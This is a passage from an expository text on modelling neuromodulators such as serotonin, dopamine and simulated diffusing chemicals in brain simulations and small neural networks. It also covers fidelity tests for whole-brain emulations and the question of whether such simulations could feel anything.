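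Deco and Kringelbach also contributed to a later study of another psychedelic, DMT. In *Transient destabilization of whole brain dynamics induced by N,N-Dimethyltryptamine (DMT)*, Piccinini, Sanz Perl and colleagues (2025) examined the temporary loss of stability the drug causes in brain activity.

### Diffusing signals in small networks

Neither of these serotonin models simulates molecules spreading between cells. Some small artificial networks include a simplified form of diffusion, but their designers built them to perform tasks rather than copy a brain.

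GasNets are an early example, modeled on nitric oxide, in which some units release a simulated gas that changes the gain of units nearby. In *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks*, Velez and Clune (2017) report that GasNets performed about as well as other kinds of network at visual navigation and at walking on two legs. Simulated diffusion could therefore control a robot, but those tasks didn't require it.

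Velez and Clune used diffusion to help a network remember. Their network had to learn which foods were nutritious and which were poisonous. The answers differed between summer and winter, and the seasons alternated for three years. Artificial networks tend to lose what they learned in summer when they learn about winter, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The score was

0.5 + (nutritious items eaten − poisonous items eaten) / total items

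Half of the items were poisonous, so a network that ate everything scored 0.5 and a perfect one scored 1.

The researchers gave each unit a position in space and added two sources of a simulated chemical, one on the left of the network that was active in summer and one on the right that was active in winter. When the network ate nutritious food, the active source released a positive signal, and when it ate poisonous food, a negative one. The signal changed learning only in nearby units, and it weakened with distance. The network therefore learned about summer on the left side and winter on the right, and catastrophic forgetting disappeared.

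The benefit came from keeping the two kinds of learning apart, and ordinary links could have kept them apart too. Velez and Clune didn't simulate the chemical's movement. They assumed that it filled its area at once, so each unit received a fixed share of the signal that depended only on its distance from the source. Linking each source to each nearby unit at the right strength would have delivered exactly the same signal. Diffusion was useful because it created a suitable pattern of links without anyone specifying each one.

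The designers also made the task easier by giving each season its own source. An animal's brain would have to work out that the season had changed and then release the right chemical in the right place.

### What fidelity tests measure

Linssen and Koene define the fidelity of an emulation as how closely it matches the person it copies. Some of their proposed tests compare neural activity, such as how often neurons fire, the time between impulses and how closely neurons synchronise. Others are psychological tests of the emulated person's memory, planning, language and social skills. The aim is to match the original rather than to get a high score, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

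Tests like these could show some effects of omitting a neuromodulator. Linssen and Koene give the example of a gene that influences how quickly the prefrontal cortex breaks down dopamine. People with more dopamine available there tend to have better working memory. A modeller who left out dopamine could still adjust other settings to give two emulated people different memory scores, but those scores wouldn't follow the changes that should occur in each person's dopamine.

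However, most of Linssen and Koene's examples test thinking and skill, and an emulation with dulled emotions might do well on them. Langley and colleagues found that volunteers on escitalopram were less sensitive to reward, which a test that counted only errors would have missed. To detect missing neuromodulation, researchers would also need to test how the emulation's choices and reported moods change after a loss, a meal or a bad night's sleep.

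Linssen and Koene say that a comprehensive set of tests would be necessary but not sufficient for judging fidelity. They assume that emulation is feasible and set aside debates about consciousness. They also note that nobody agrees on which mental capacities would give an emulation moral status, which makes it hard to design a test for those capacities.

Measures of brain activity can't settle whether a simulation feels anything. Cofré, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Whole-brain models to explore altered states of consciousness from the bottom up*, recommend comparing real and simulated brains by their Lempel-Ziv complexity, which indicates how hard a signal is to compress. In people, this complexity tends to fall under anaesthesia and rise on psychedelics. It is a useful sign of consciousness because researchers have checked it against people whose condition they already knew. But random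 noise is also very hard to compress, and nobody thinks it is conscious, so the same level of complexity could mean something different in a simulation.

A closer fit to brain scans isn't evidence of feeling either. Deco and colleagues' model matches some statistics of the brain on LSD, but it consists of average activity in 90 regions, and few people would say that it experiences music as profound. Better learning isn't evidence of feeling for similar reasons. Velez and Clune's network avoids poison more reliably with diffusing signals, but a designer could get the same behaviour with direct links, and nothing suggests that either version feels bad when poisoned.

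Researchers could ask a full emulation of a person how it felt, which would give them evidence that these models can't provide. Linssen and Koene suggest giving emulated people simulated drugs and then a questionnaire on mystical experience. Researchers could, for example, test simulated LSD with and without simulated ketanserin, because *Changes in global and thalamic brain connectivity in LSD-induced altered states* reports that real ketanserin blocks both the neural and the felt effects of LSD.

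If simulated LSD changed the emulation's answers as the drug changes a living person's, and for the same internal reasons, functionalists would have good grounds to believe those answers. Searle would still say that the simulation had only calculated what a person would report. An emulation without serotonin receptors would fail this test because the simulated LSD would have nothing to act on. Failing wouldn't show that it had no feelings, since a person given ketanserin, which blocks LSD's effects, fails too.
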